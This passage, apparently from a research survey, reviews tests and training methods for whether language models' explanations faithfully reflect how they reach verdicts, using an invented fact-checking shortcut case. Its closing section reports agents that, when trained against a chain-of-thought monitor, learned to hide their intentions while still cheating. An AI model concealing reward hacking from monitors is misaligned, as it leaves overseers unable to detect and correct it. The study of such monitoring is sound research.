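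Despite these doubts, verbalisers are already in use. According to Bazzani and Mossing, researchers commonly use NLAs to audit models before release. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's interpretability team now prioritises work that can help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so their visible output may give less warning of trouble. Lindsey thinks this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect activations directly.

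A monitor can be useful even if its descriptions are often wrong in the details, because investigators can follow up what it flags with other methods. Someone who reads a verbaliser's text as the justification for a verdict usually can't check it with other methods.

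## Testing whether an explanation reflects the model's decision

Suppose a fact-checking model receives a claim, the speaker's name and some evidence. In its training data, most claims by Senator Hale were false and most by Senator Ortiz were true. The head that predicts the verdict has learned to use only the speaker's name, while the decoder summarises the evidence. Hale now claims that unemployment in her state has doubled since 2020. According to the evidence, the rate was 4% in 2020 and is 5% now. The model predicts "false" and gives the explanation that unemployment rose by only one percentage point. The verdict is right and the summary is accurate, but the model would have rated the same claim "true" if Ortiz had made it.

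A model trained on PolitiFact's data could learn to predict verdicts partly from the speaker, as Wang's early model did. This shortcut would be even harder to spot in a label-first model, because the decoder can select evidence to fit the verdict.

Nobody knows the true reason for a real model's verdict, so existing faithfulness scores are only proxies, as *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) points out. We know the true reason for Hale's verdict because the case is invented, so the case can show what each kind of test would detect.

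### Agreement with a separate judge

Brand and colleagues tested whether E-BART's explanations match its verdicts. They trained another BART model, the judge, to predict the correct label of an e-FEVER claim from the claim and its explanation in the dataset. They then gave the judge E-BART's explanations instead and counted how often its verdict matched E-BART's. They did the same for Separate-BART, which consists of two unconnected models.

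| Model | Agreement, three labels | Agreement, without "not enough info" |
|---|---|---|
| E-BART | 86.8% | 91.8% |
| Separate-BART | 85.8% | 90.4% |

Brand and colleagues see this as some evidence that joint models are more consistent, though "not conclusive proof". The 85.8% is more informative, because Separate-BART's explanations come from a model that had no part in the verdict and so cannot reflect how the other model reached it. The explanations and verdicts still agree most of the time because both models usually draw the right conclusion from the same evidence. Similarly, two journalists who check a claim independently will often give it the same rating, but neither article describes the other journalist's reasoning.

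Only the extra percentage point could come from a connection inside E-BART. The test probably covered more than 10,000 claims, so sampling error is unlikely to explain the whole difference. But Brand and colleagues compared one training run of each system, with different batch sizes, and another pair of runs might differ by as much.

Agreement is necessary because a summary that supports "true" can hardly be the reason for the verdict "false", but it isn't sufficient. For Hale's claim, the judge reads that unemployment rose from 4% to 5%, infers "false" and agrees with the model, even though the model used the shortcut. The test could still expose the shortcut when Hale says something true, because the head still predicts "false" but the decoder summarises evidence in her favour, so the judge disagrees. A label-first model could pass the test even then by choosing evidence that makes Hale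 look wrong.

A faithful explanation could also do worse on this test than an unfaithful one. An honest explanation from this model would be "Hale said it", but a judge trained only on sound explanations may not predict "false" from that.

*FRAME* (Chan, Nie and colleagues, 2022) sets three requirements for scores that measure how consistent an explanation is with a label. A score should rank an explanation that only repeats the label, such as the word "false", above all others, because nothing can be more consistent with a label than the label itself. It should also change when an explanation's meaning changes and stay stable when the model's accuracy varies. None of the existing scores it tested met all three requirements. The paper attributes this to the observer models behind the scores, which bring in knowledge from pretraining, so it is unclear how much of a correct guess is due to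 the explanation.

### Predicting the model's output

A model is simulatable if an observer can predict its output. An explanation should make this easier, so one can measure how much the observer improves after reading it. But the observer may improve just because the explanation gives away the answer. Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, correct for this by dividing explanations into two groups. An explanation leaks ($k=1$) if the observer can predict the model's output from the explanation alone, and otherwise it doesn't ($k=0$). The score for each group is the observer's average improvement, and the final score, LAS, is the plain average of the two:

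$$\text{LAS}_k=\frac{1}{n_k}\sum_{i:\,k_i=k}\Big(\mathbb{1}[\hat y_i\mid x_i,\hat e_i]-\mathbb{1}[\hat y_i\mid x_i]\Big) \qquad\qquad \text{LAS}=\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\text{LAS}_0+\text{LAS}_1\right)$$

Here $x_i$ is the input, $\hat e_i$ the explanation, $\hat y_i$ the model's output and $n_k$ the size of the group. The term $\mathbb{1}[\hat y_i\mid x_i,\hat e_i]$ is 1 if the observer predicts the output correctly from the input and the explanation, and 0 if not. The other term is defined the same way, except that the observer sees only the input.

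Take 100 invented explanations, 80 of which leak:

| Group | Explanations | Correct from input alone | Correct with explanation | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaking | 80 | 70 | 80 | +12.5 points |
| Not leaking | 20 | 12 | 10 | −10 points |

Without the correction for leakage, the explanations seem to help, because the observer's accuracy rises from 82% to 90%. The leakage-adjusted simulatability (LAS) score is only 1.25 points, because the explanations that don't give away the answer made the observer less accurate.

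Hase and colleagues used this score to compare joint models with serial-task (ST) models, in which one T5 model writes explanations and a second uses them to predict the label. Each type had two versions, one that writes an explanation from the input alone and one whose explanation depends on a label. The label-dependent serial model writes an explanation for every possible label and then chooses among them. The observer was another T5 model, trained to predict the tested model's outputs.

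| Source of the explanations | LAS on e-SNLI | LAS on CoS-E |
|---|---|---|
| People | 4.31 | 14.73 |
| Joint, from the input alone | −15.83 | −7.07 |
| Joint, after the label | 4.34 | −1.31 |
| Serial, from the input alone | 0.55 | 3.76 |
| Serial, one for each label | 6.74 | 10.32 |

The serial models scored higher than their joint counterparts in all four comparisons, although the gap between 4.34 and 6.74 is well within the margins of error of about four points each. The joint model that generated explanations from the input alone did worst on both datasets because its non-leaking explanations tended to mislead the observer. This model is the closest of the four to Cekinel and Karagoz's design.

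On e-SNLI, all four models score between 19.4 and 20.9 on BLEU, a word-overlap measure similar to ROUGE, so measuring word overlap would not have revealed any of this.

LAS has problems too. Hase and colleagues estimate that about 97% of human explanations on e-SNLI leak the label. The remaining 3%, roughly 300 of the 10,000 test pairs, therefore account for half of the human score. Three of the researchers also acted as the observer for 600 cases. Their judgments of leakage matched the T5 observer's fairly well, with a rank correlation of 0.53, but the correlation was only 0.29 for the LAS of individual explanations. Crowdworkers' ratings of the explanations were only weakly related to LAS. The best predictor of a high rating was whether the explanation leaked the label.

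In Hale's case, the score depends on what the observer knows. An observer trained on the model's outputs can learn the rule about names and predict "false" without reading the summary, so the summary adds nothing and scores about zero. A person who doesn't know the rule would find the summary helpful for predicting "false", so it would score well despite being unfaithful.

Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2022), in *REV*, address a different gap. An explanation can help the observer without adding any information, as when "the mushrooms can be kept fresh in the refrigerator" explains the answer "refrigerator". REV compares each explanation with an empty restatement of this kind:

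$$\text{REV}=\log p(y\mid r,b)-\log p(y\mid b)$$

Here $y$ is the label, $r$ the explanation and $b$ the restatement, and a separately trained model supplies each probability. Empty restatements scored low on REV but high on LAS. REV measures how much new support an explanation gives the label, which is weak evidence of faithfulness. The unemployment figures in Hale's summary are new and support "false", so the summary would score well on REV.

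### Noise and shared input words

Wiegreffe and colleagues looked for a connection between the label and the explanation inside joint T5 models that write the label first. They first added random noise to the vectors of the input words. If the label and the explanation depend on the same processing, they should fail at about the same noise level. On CoS-E, both were fairly stable up to a noise variance of 15 and broke down at 20. For the question about eating a hamburger with friends, the model answered "have fun" with a sensible reason up to 15. At 20, it gave no valid answer and explained that "a hamburger is a hamburger". The results on e-SNLI led to the same conclusion.

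The second test asks whether both outputs depend on the same words. It has three steps:

1. Gradients identify the input words that matter most for the label and those that matter most for the explanation.
2. The program masks the top 10%, 20% or 30% of the words that matter for one output.
3. A newly trained model learns from the masked inputs, and the researchers measure how much its *other* output suffers compared with masking random words.

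Masking the words that mattered for the label harmed the explanations more than masking random words did, and masking the words that mattered for the explanation harmed label prediction more than random masking did. This held on e-SNLI and both versions of CoS-E. Wiegreffe and colleagues describe both properties as necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness.

The noise test would miss Hale's case, because adding noise to every input word degrades the name and the unemployment figures at the same time. It might not even distinguish joint models from unconnected ones, since two separate T5 models start from the same pretrained encoder and could well fail at similar noise levels.

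The test for shared words has a better chance of detecting a model that bases its verdict on the name and its summary on the figures, since masking the name should do little harm to the summary and masking the figures should do little harm to the verdict. But the test gives an average over a whole dataset, so a model that goes by the name for one claim in ten and by the evidence for the rest would probably pass. Retraining is also a problem, because a new model that never sees the names may learn to use the evidence. The test then shows which words are useful for the task, and these may not be the words the original model relied on for a particular claim.

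### Inserting words and rebuilding inputs

A more direct approach is to change the input and see whether the explanation accounts for what happens to the prediction. *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations* (Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues, 2023) does this in two ways.

Their counterfactual test inserts a few words into the input. If the prediction changes, the new explanation should mention at least one of those words. In one example, the first sentence describes a man in a black suit and the second says "a tall person in a suit". The model predicts "neutral" because not all men are tall. When "blue" is inserted before "suit", the model predicts a contradiction, which is reasonable because the first suit is black. But its explanation, "a man is not a tall person", doesn't mention "blue".

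The insertions are either random adjectives and adverbs or the output of a T5 model trained to find words that change the prediction. Each method tries four words or phrases at each of four positions.

The second test rebuilds an input from the reasons in the explanation. If those reasons were enough for the prediction, the model should make the same prediction on the rebuilt input. For a pair about people outside a building, the model predicted "neutral" and explained that "just because people are talking does not mean they are having a chat". The rebuilt pair is "People are talking" and "They are having a chat", for which the model predicted "entailment".

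Atanasova and colleagues ran the tests on the same four designs as Hase and colleagues. They also used ComVE, a set of sentence pairs in which one sentence in each pair violates common sense. The table shows the percentage of all test examples for which a test found an unfaithful explanation.

| Design | Insertion, e-SNLI | Insertion, CoS-E | Insertion, ComVE | Rebuilding, e-SNLI | Rebuilding, ComVE |
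|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint, from the input alone | 34.6 | 51.1 | 48.2 | 7.7 | 36.9 |
| Joint, after the label | 31.1 | 48.6 | 42.9 | 7.8 | 40.3 |
| Separate, from the input alone | 35.6 | 59.0 | 48.7 | 9.7 | 22.7 |
| Separate, one for each label | 37.0 | 52.0 | 51.9 | 9.3 | 28.5 |

The rebuilding rates on e-SNLI look low partly because the program could rebuild only 39% to 45% of the inputs. It relies on explanations that follow a template, such as "X is the same as Y". Among the inputs it could rebuild, between 17% and 24% led to a different prediction. (The text of the paper gives a maximum of 14% for e-SNLI, which doesn't match the 9.7% in its results.)

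These numbers don't estimate how often explanations are unfaithful on ordinary inputs, because the program makes up to 32 attempts per example and needs only one success. Atanasova and colleagues note that more attempts would find more failures. The program changed the prediction for 57% to 67% of examples. When it did, the explanation left out the inserted words about half the time on e-SNLI and 74% to 88% of the time on the other two datasets. An inserted word may also change the prediction indirectly, by shifting the model's attention to another part of the input. Atanasova and colleagues think this is rare, but did not test it.

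Joint models failed the insertion test less often than their separate counterparts in all six comparisons, but failed the rebuilding test more often on ComVE. Atanasova and colleagues conclude that no design is consistently more faithful. Serial models score higher on LAS. The choice of test can therefore determine whether joint training appears to make explanations more or less faithful.

A random adjective is unlikely to reveal anything in Hale's case, because the verdict depends on a name. Replacing "Hale" with "Ortiz" would be decisive. The swap changes the verdict to "true", so a summary that still mentions only unemployment has left out the cause. This test works even if a label-first model writes a different summary to support "true", provided the summary doesn't mention the name. Rebuilding the input is less reliable here, because the rebuilt claim would contain the unemployment figures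 but no name. If the head then relies on the evidence, it will predict "false" again and the summary will pass.

A model could also pass the insertion test by copying its whole input into every explanation. The inserted word would always appear, and the reader would learn nothing about which words mattered. Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025), in *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale*, avoid this problem by measuring a correlation. For each insertion, they record whether the prediction changed ($I$) and whether the explanation mentioned the word ($E$), both as 0 or 1:

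$$\text{faithfulness}=\operatorname{corr}(E,\,I)$$

If a model's explanations mention 90% of the words that changed its prediction and 90% of those that didn't, it gets 90% on the original test but a correlation of zero. To get a high correlation, it has to mention influential words more often than others.

The correlation also depends on how many insertions change the prediction, and most random insertions don't. Siegel and colleagues therefore propose a second score, which treats each mention of a word as a guess that the word mattered. They ask the model for both concise and comprehensive explanations and measure how well the mentions separate influential words from the rest.

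### Self-explanations of large language models

These early tests used T5 models fine-tuned on human explanations. Current language models can explain an answer on request without such training, and researchers call the result a self-explanation. Siegel and colleagues tested 75 models with 500 million to 72 billion parameters and found that larger and more capable models scored higher on all the study's faithfulness measures.

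The larger models can still give explanations that don't account for a change in their verdict. Qwen2.5-72B was given a description of an older man sweeping the ground while someone entered a building, and had to decide whether the man was outdoors. It gave "neutral" a probability of 99.8%. When "building" was changed to "greyish building", it gave "entailment" a probability of 93.8%. Its explanation was that sweeping the ground implies being outdoors, but the man was sweeping the ground in the first version too.

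*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) describes a test in which the model itself has to edit the input so that its prediction would change. The researchers then run the edited input to check whether the prediction does change. For Hale's claim, a model might change the current unemployment rate from 5% to 8%. If the verdict stays "false", it did not depend on that change.

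Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) reach a more favourable conclusion in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and found that a model's self-explanations helped other models predict its behaviour. Older tests often planted a misleading hint and checked whether the model's explanation mentioned using it. Mayne and colleagues argue that such tests become uninformative as models stop following the hints. They quote Anthropic's 2025 documentation for Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the company said it had no "viable dedicated evaluations for reasoning faithfulness".

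Their test uses cases from real datasets, such as patient records, and asks questions like whether a patient has heart disease. The model answers and explains its answer. Another model, the predictor, then has to say how the first model will answer for a similar patient whose record differs in at most two features. It does this once without the explanation and once with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

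$$\text{NSG}=\frac{A_{\text{with}}-A_{\text{without}}}{1-A_{\text{without}}}$$

Here $A$ is the predictor's accuracy. An explanation that raises accuracy from 70% to 79% removes 9 of the 30 percentage points of error, so it scores 30%. Across 7,000 pairs of cases and five predictors, the models scored between 11% and 37%.

The models cannot reach a perfect score because their answers are partly random. Mayne and colleagues ran two models repeatedly to estimate the highest score each could achieve. The estimated maximum was 78% for Qwen3-32B, which scored 36%, and 91% for Gemma-3-27B, which scored 35%. Randomness therefore accounts for less than half of the gap between each model's score and 100%.

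A predictor might also benefit from any sensible explanation, regardless of its source. Mayne and colleagues checked this by substituting explanations from a different family of models that had given the same answer.

| Model family | Own explanation | Another family's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
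| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

Models explained themselves better than models from other families did, which Mayne and colleagues interpret as evidence of self-knowledge. But between 88% and 95% of the benefit remained when a model from another family wrote the explanation. As with Separate-BART, most of the score seems to come from different models finding similar reasons for the same answer. The explanations could still be correct, since an outsider can also describe someone's reasons correctly. But only two to four percentage points are left as evidence that a model reports something about itself that an outsider could not work out.

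Some explanations misled every predictor, in 6% of cases for the best models and 15% for the smallest. In one example, which is close to the senators' case, GPT-5.2 had to decide whether a car should continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, citing the principle of not taking active measures when the numbers are equal. When the men and women changed places, it chose to swerve. The principle would have given the same answer both times, so it cannot be the whole reason. Each model answered each question only once, so a single reversal could be chance, but Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly on the same question.

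Explanations were least useful for such moral dilemmas, scoring 6% on average, compared with 43% for predicting diabetes. Concealed bias does not seem to be the usual problem, though. When the models predicted people's incomes, explanations were no more likely to be misleading after a change in sex, race or age than after other changes. They were more likely to be misleading after a change in education or occupation, perhaps because the role of these factors is harder to put into words.

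### Changing the label on a summary

The closest experiment to swapping Hale's name for Ortiz's tested language models that judge summaries. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) gave five small open models pairs of summaries and asked which was better and why. In most of the experiments, one language model had written both summaries as paraphrases of each other, so they differed little in quality. The researchers changed only the labels, which said whether a language model or an older program had written each summary. The judges saw no labels, true labels, swapped labels or a meaningless badge.

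In one condition, the judges first saw swapped labels and then learned the true ones. They changed their verdict in 76% to 85% of cases, although the summaries were the same. When they had to write down evidence for each criterion before giving a preference, the rate fell to 5% to 22%.

The explanations also changed when the verdict did not. Tapwal and colleagues report an average difference of 0.75 to 0.81 between explanations with and without labels, where their formula gives 0 for identical meanings and 1 for opposite ones. It is hard to believe that two texts defending the same choice would have nearly opposite meanings, so the number may instead be the share of explanations that changed noticeably.

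Any change to the prompt is likely to alter the explanation's wording, so it matters more whether the new explanation favours the label. Mistral-7B's explanations leaned towards the label in about 43% of cases and Llama-3.1-8B's in 25% to 35%, while the other three models' explanations did so in at most 10%. Tapwal and colleagues give no confidence intervals. They regard stability under such changes as necessary but not sufficient for a reliable explanation. A judge that ignores the labels could still choose a summary for its length and cite accuracy in its explanation.

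### Are these tests suitable for language models?

*From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) argues that existing faithfulness tests, many of which change the input, are unsuitable for self-explanations. One reason is that language models can answer the same question differently on different runs, so a changed answer may have nothing to do with the edit. Models also react to trivial changes, such as a missing comma. When a test removes the words that an explanation cites, the model may give the same answer from its own knowledge. Edited text can also look unnatural, which may cause a refusal or give the model patterns to exploit.

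They propose judging self-explanations by whether they help people make better decisions. A medical system could, for example, present the evidence for and against each diagnosis and leave the choice to the doctor. But they concede that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation, so their proposal still needs a way to detect one.

Most of these objections apply to how researchers have run the tests, and better experiments can meet them. Mayne and colleagues' study already addresses many of them. Its changed inputs are real cases from the same datasets, so they are natural. Several features can change at once, so the test does not assume that each one acts independently. Repeated runs show how much of the error is due to randomness. The score compares predictions made with and without the explanation, so a model does not score higher just for being predictable.

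Two of the objections support the tests. If a missing comma changes a verdict, an explanation that cites only the evidence has left out part of the cause. If the verdict stays the same without the cited evidence, that evidence was not necessary for it. Herrewijnen and colleagues acknowledge that this second result can count as a sign of unfaithfulness.

Mayne and colleagues' main results concern yes-or-no questions about short lists of features, and they warn that an average score gives no guarantee for an individual explanation. Fact-checking is harder to test because the evidence is a long text. A tester can swap two senators' names and still have a readable article, then run each version many times, with a comma removed as a control. If the verdict changes far more often when the names are swapped than when the comma is removed, the summary has omitted a cause. If the tester removes a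 paragraph of evidence instead, an unchanged verdict is hard to interpret, because the rest of the article may refer back to that paragraph or repeat the same fact.

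## Training methods that tie the explanation to the verdict

A weighted sum of two losses scores the verdict and the explanation separately, so it does not favour explanations that match their verdicts. Suppose a model processes two claims, gets one verdict wrong and writes one summary that supports the wrong verdict. Each mistake adds the same amount to the loss whichever claim it concerns. If both mistakes concern the same claim, each summary supports the verdict the model gave. If they concern different claims, each summary contradicts that verdict, but the joint loss is the same. Researchers have tried to encourage consistency by rewarding good explanations, adding a term to the loss or adjusting the model's activations.

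### A classifier that reads the explanation

Liu, Yin and Wang (2018), in *Towards Explainable NLP*, built a judge into the training, much like the one Brand and colleagues later used as a test. Their model reads a long product review from the website PCMag and predicts the product's rating, from 1 to 5 in half steps. It also writes three short comments, on the product's strengths, its weaknesses and the product as a whole. Each review comes with human-written versions of these comments, which Liu and colleagues treat as the explanation for the rating.

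They first trained a separate classifier to predict the rating from the human comments alone. For each training review, they then compared three probabilities, all of them for the correct rating. The main model gives it $p_{\text{model}}$ after reading the review. The classifier gives it $p_{\text{human}}$ after reading the human comments and $p_{\text{gen}}$ after reading the generated ones. The explanation factor and the new loss are

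$$EF = |p_{\text{gen}}-p_{\text{human}}| + |p_{\text{gen}}-p_{\text{model}}| \qquad\qquad L_{\text{final}} = L\,(1+EF)$$

where $L$ is the ordinary joint loss. Suppose the classifier gives the correct rating 90% after reading the human comments, and the main model gives it 80%. If the generated comments bring the classifier to only 30%, the factor is 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1, and the loss for this review more than doubles. If they bring it to 85%, the factor is 0.1.

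The factor works less well when the main model is wrong. Suppose the main model gives the correct rating a probability of only 20%, while the human comments lead to 90%. The factor is then 0.7 for any generated comments that lead to a probability between 20% and 90%, because one term falls by as much as the other rises. Comments that fit the mistaken prediction therefore get the same penalty as comments that fit the correct rating.

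The factor also ignores how the probability is spread over the other eight ratings. For example, the model might predict 2 stars and write comments that suggest 4.5 when the correct rating is 3. If 3 stars has a 10% probability under both the prediction and the comments, the second term is zero despite the mismatch. Gradients also cannot pass through a choice of words, so the factor may act mainly as a weight that makes mismatched reviews count for more. Training would then push the model harder towards the correct rating and the human comments on those reviews, but not directly towards agreement between its own rating and comments.

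The gains were modest. Accuracy on 1,356 test reviews rose from 42.58% to 43.67%, a gain of about 15 reviews, which is smaller than the standard error of each figure (about 1.3 points). The comments improved more clearly, with single-word overlap with the human ones rising by 2.6 to 4 points. Liu and colleagues also had crowdworkers compare comments for 100 reviews that both versions of the model had rated correctly, which leaves out the cases where the factor is weakest. The crowdworkers found the new comments more closely related to the rating in 51% of cases and the old ones in 42%. Some comments are still odd, such as one that lists a monitor's "relatively high contrast ratio", normally a strength, as a weakness.

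Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a factor near zero doesn't guarantee comments close to the human ones, so they kept the ordinary loss. A low factor doesn't guarantee faithfulness either. For example, the invented model rates Senator Hale's unemployment claim false because of her name, but its summary gives the real figures. A classifier that reads the summary would also predict "false", so the factor would be close to zero and would add almost no penalty for the shortcut.

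### Making the explanation depend on the label

In a label-first model, the explanation may not depend on the label that precedes it. *Few Shot Rationale Generation using Self-Training with Dual Teachers* (Veerubhotla, Poddar and colleagues, 2023) measured how often this happens by replacing the label in a T5 model's output with each possible label in turn and letting the model continue. An ordinary joint model wrote a different explanation for each label on only 72.6% of inputs, averaged over three datasets.

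Their remedy, masked label regularisation, trains the model to be unsure what to write when it cannot see the label. They split the work between two T5 models, one that predicts the label and one that writes an explanation $e$ from the input $x$ and the label $y$. The second model has the loss

$$L = -\ln p(e\mid x,y)\;-\;\lambda\,H(e\mid x), \qquad \lambda = 0.0001$$

The first term is the usual cross-entropy. For the second, the program replaces the label with mask tokens and computes the entropy $H$, a measure of uncertainty, for each of the model's next-word predictions. If the model gives one word 98% and another 2%, the entropy is about 0.10. If it gives each of them 50%, the entropy is about 0.69. Because of the minus sign, more uncertainty lowers the loss.

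The entropy term's weight is so small that the term can change the loss by at most about 0.001 per token, since the maximum entropy over T5's roughly 32,000 tokens is about 10. The term still had a large effect, perhaps because the first loss term never covers inputs without a label and so does little to counteract it.

Veerubhotla and colleagues assumed that only 100 examples per class had human labels and explanations. They used the two models to label and explain the rest of the data, then trained a joint model on the results. This final model's loss doesn't include the entropy term, and the model learns only from the texts that the regularised model wrote. The scores are averages over three datasets and three training runs.

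| Final model | Different explanation for every label | Simulatability |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary joint model | 72.6% | 5.60 |
| Two teachers, no regularisation | 78.4% | 7.62 (recalculated: 8.23) |
| Two teachers, with regularisation | 88.7% | 7.88 |

The explanations became more sensitive to the label. Most of the gain came from ComVE, the common-sense task, where the share rose from 54.8% to 74.7%. But simulatability, the degree to which an explanation helps an observer predict the model's output, hardly changed. Veerubhotla and colleagues report a small rise, from 7.62 to 7.88, but their three separate scores without regularisation (6.01, 17.96 and 0.73) average 8.23, so simulatability may have fallen slightly.

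One reason may be that the test counts any difference between explanations, even a single word. Veerubhotla and colleagues call this kind of dependence a necessary condition for faithfulness, and their examples show why it isn't sufficient. With regularisation, the model writes a separate argument for each label, and its arguments for wrong labels are wrong. They consider this desirable because it shows the user why the model made a prediction. But if a model can argue for any label it receives, the user learns little from its argument about how the label was chosen. If the predictor rated Hale's claim false because of her name, but would have rated it true had Ortiz made it, the explanation model would argue for "false" in the first case and "true" in the second.

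The entropy term may also discourage useful behaviour, because it penalises the model for predicting the explanation from the evidence alone. When the evidence is clear, a good explainer should be able to predict much of the explanation before it is given the verdict, such as that unemployment rose from 4% to 5%.

### Rewarding explanations that help a weaker model

The two previous methods compare the model with human explanations, but Si, Wang and colleagues (2025) used none in *FaithLens*. They trained an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 to decide whether a document supports a claim and to explain the decision. They call an unsupported claim a "faithfulness hallucination", so in their paper a "faithful" claim is one that the document supports. The model writes a chain of thought (its working), then an explanation for the user, then the label.

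For the first stage of training, the larger model DeepSeek-V3.2-Think wrote all three parts for existing claims and documents. Si and colleagues kept an example only if it passed three filters:

1. DeepSeek's label matches the one in the dataset.
2. The explanation makes the correct label more likely. The program measures this with perplexity, which for a label of one token is 1 divided by its probability. An untrained Llama receives the document, the claim and the chain of thought, and its perplexity for the correct label has to fall when it also receives the explanation.
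3. The example is useful for varied cases. When Llama sees it as a demonstration, perplexity has to fall on at least half of a varied set of other examples.

The filters reduced the data from about 52,000 examples to 28,000. The second stage is reinforcement learning, with a reward that is a plain sum:

$$R = R_{\text{verdict}} + R_{\text{explanation}} + R_{\text{format}}$$

FaithLens's reward has three parts, each of which is 0 or 1. The verdict reward is 1 if the label is correct, and the format reward is 1 if the output has the required tags. The explanation reward is 1 if a "novice" model, an untrained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, predicts the correct label when given the document, the claim and the explanation. FaithLens's own label is not used to calculate the explanation reward.

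The reward therefore has the same gap as the joint loss. With a correctly formatted output, FaithLens gets a reward of 3 if both its label and the novice's are right, 2 if only one is right, and 1 if both are wrong. Two mistakes across two claims give a total of 4 whether they fall on the same claim (1 + 3) or on different claims (2 + 2). When FaithLens gets a label wrong, it is rewarded more for an explanation that contradicts the label than for one that supports it. FaithLens writes the label after the explanation, which probably keeps the two consistent most of the time, but the reward doesn't enforce this.

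Unlike Hase and colleagues' leakage-adjusted score, this score also doesn't adjust for what the novice would have answered without the explanation, or for explanations that only state the label. An explanation that consists only of "the document does not support this claim" could earn the full reward if the novice believes it.

FaithLens averages a macro F1 of 86.4 over 12 datasets, compared with 56.3 for the untrained Llama and 86.1 for GPT-5.2. Si and colleagues removed each part of the training in turn to find out what it contributes. GPT-4.1 scored the explanations out of 100 for readability, helpfulness and informativeness.

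| Training | Macro F1 | Explanation score |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 86.4 | 90.4 |
| Without the explanation filter | 85.8 | 83.4 |
| Without the explanation reward | 85.7 | 84.7 |
| Without any reinforcement learning | 82.6 | 83.8 |

The explanation reward added 5.7 points to the explanation score but only 0.7 to the verdicts' macro F1. The verdict reward did roughly the reverse. GPT-4.1 judged only explanations of correct predictions, and none of its three criteria measured whether an explanation describes how the model reached its label. People who compared 120 FaithLens explanations with GPT-4o's more often preferred those from FaithLens for helpfulness and informativeness, but not for readability.

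GPT-4.1 gave FaithLens's chain of thought, which the explanation reward does not score, only 75.5. Si and colleagues take this as a sign that a chain of thought makes a poor explanation. But the model writes its chain of thought first, and that text may well determine the label. If so, the chain of thought is closer to the cause of the label than the higher-scoring explanation, which presents the reasoning to the reader.

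### Steering the verdict and the text together

In *REFLEX*, Kong, Gao and colleagues (2025) modify the model's activations, which affect both the verdict and the explanation. Their system receives only the claim and writes the verdict before the explanation. They avoid retrieving evidence partly because retrieval is slow and partly because they think outside evidence can introduce errors.

Kong and colleagues fine-tune a language model on fact-checkers' verdicts and explanations, then compare it with the original model on the training claims. They assume that fine-tuning improved the style of reasoning where only the fine-tuned model is right, and distorted factual knowledge where only the original is right. From these cases they compute directions in the activations, called steering vectors. They then push the model towards the "reasoning" direction or away from the "knowledge loss" direction,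 whichever most raises the probability of the correct verdict.

The same direction also serves to edit the explanation. For each token $t$ in layer $l$, the program measures how closely the activation $h$ points along the chosen vector $s$:

$$a_{l,t} = \frac{h_{l,t}\cdot s_l}{\lVert h_{l,t}\rVert\,\lVert s_l\rVert}$$

The score runs from −1 to 1. According to Kong and colleagues, stretches of text with many negative scores tend to be redundant or irrelevant. The program suppresses them.

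Steering with vectors from just 465 examples raised LLaMA-2-7B's macro F1 from 60.59 to 64.99 on RAW-FC, a set of real fact-checks with three labels. ChatGPT also rated the explanations slightly less misleading (1.79, down from 1.90). Results elsewhere were uneven. On LIAR-RAW, another set of fact-checks, macro F1 rose from 43.05 to 50.59 with vectors from RAW-FC, but by only 0.01 with LIAR-RAW's own vectors. With the newer Qwen-3-8B, applying vectors from LIAR-RAW to RAW-FC lowered macro F1 by 17.31 points.

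Kong and colleagues follow research that calls an explanation faithful if it is consistent with its context, its instructions and its own logic. They also describe research that uses the word as Jacovi and Goldberg do, for an explanation that matches the reasoning behind a prediction. They doubt that language models have genuine reasoning to report, so they take human explanations as the target. In their sense, an explanation that never contradicts itself or the verdict is faithful even if the reasoning it gives did not produce the verdict.

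Steering could even strengthen a shortcut. Suppose fine-tuning teaches a model to distrust claims that mention Hale. The claims that the fine-tuned model gets right and the original gets wrong will then include many that mention her, and the "reasoning" direction will partly encode her name. Steering the model in that direction makes it rely more on the name, while the editing step removes text that conflicts with the verdict. Leaving out the evidence increases this risk, because the model can then rely only on its memory and the wording of the claim.

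The experiments contain some evidence that learning to explain affects the verdict. Kong and colleagues computed a direction from the difference between models trained with and without explanations, then applied it to a LLaMA-2 model that outputs only a verdict. Macro F1 on RAW-FC rose from 26.44 to 34.82. The starting score was very low, below the 35.61 the model achieved before fine-tuning. But this model doesn't write an explanation, so the gain can't come from basing the verdict on one.

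### When pressure on the text changes only the text

When training rewards a model for the explanation it writes, the model may learn to earn a higher reward without changing how it reaches its verdict. The clearest evidence of this comes from the written reasoning of large language models, where developers can compare the text with what the model did.

If developers penalise a model whenever its written reasoning mentions a shortcut, the model can avoid the penalty by giving up the shortcut or by taking it without mentioning it. Someone who reads only the reasoning can't tell which happened. To keep written reasoning useful for monitoring, Google avoids training its models directly against the monitors that read it or using those monitors' output as a training signal, according to its safety report on Gemini 4 Argon (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Gemini 4 Argon*, 2026).

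OpenAI observed such concealment in agents whose reward depended partly on a monitor that read their chain of thought (*CoT Monitoring*, 2025). A little of this training made the agents more capable and better behaved, but with too much they wrote chains of thought that hid their intentions and still cheated at a significant rate. The harm depends on how strongly the training shapes the text, so a weak penalty such as Veerubhotla and colleagues' may be safer than prolonged reinforcement learning.

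Whether the reasoning stays readable also depends on the reward. *Predicting when RL training breaks chain of thought* distinguishes rewards on the text that conflict with the task from those that support it or are unrelated to it. In one experiment, a length penalty led a model tracking coin flips to use abbreviations that a reader could no longer interpret with certainty. Rewards that did not conflict with the task left the reasoning readable.

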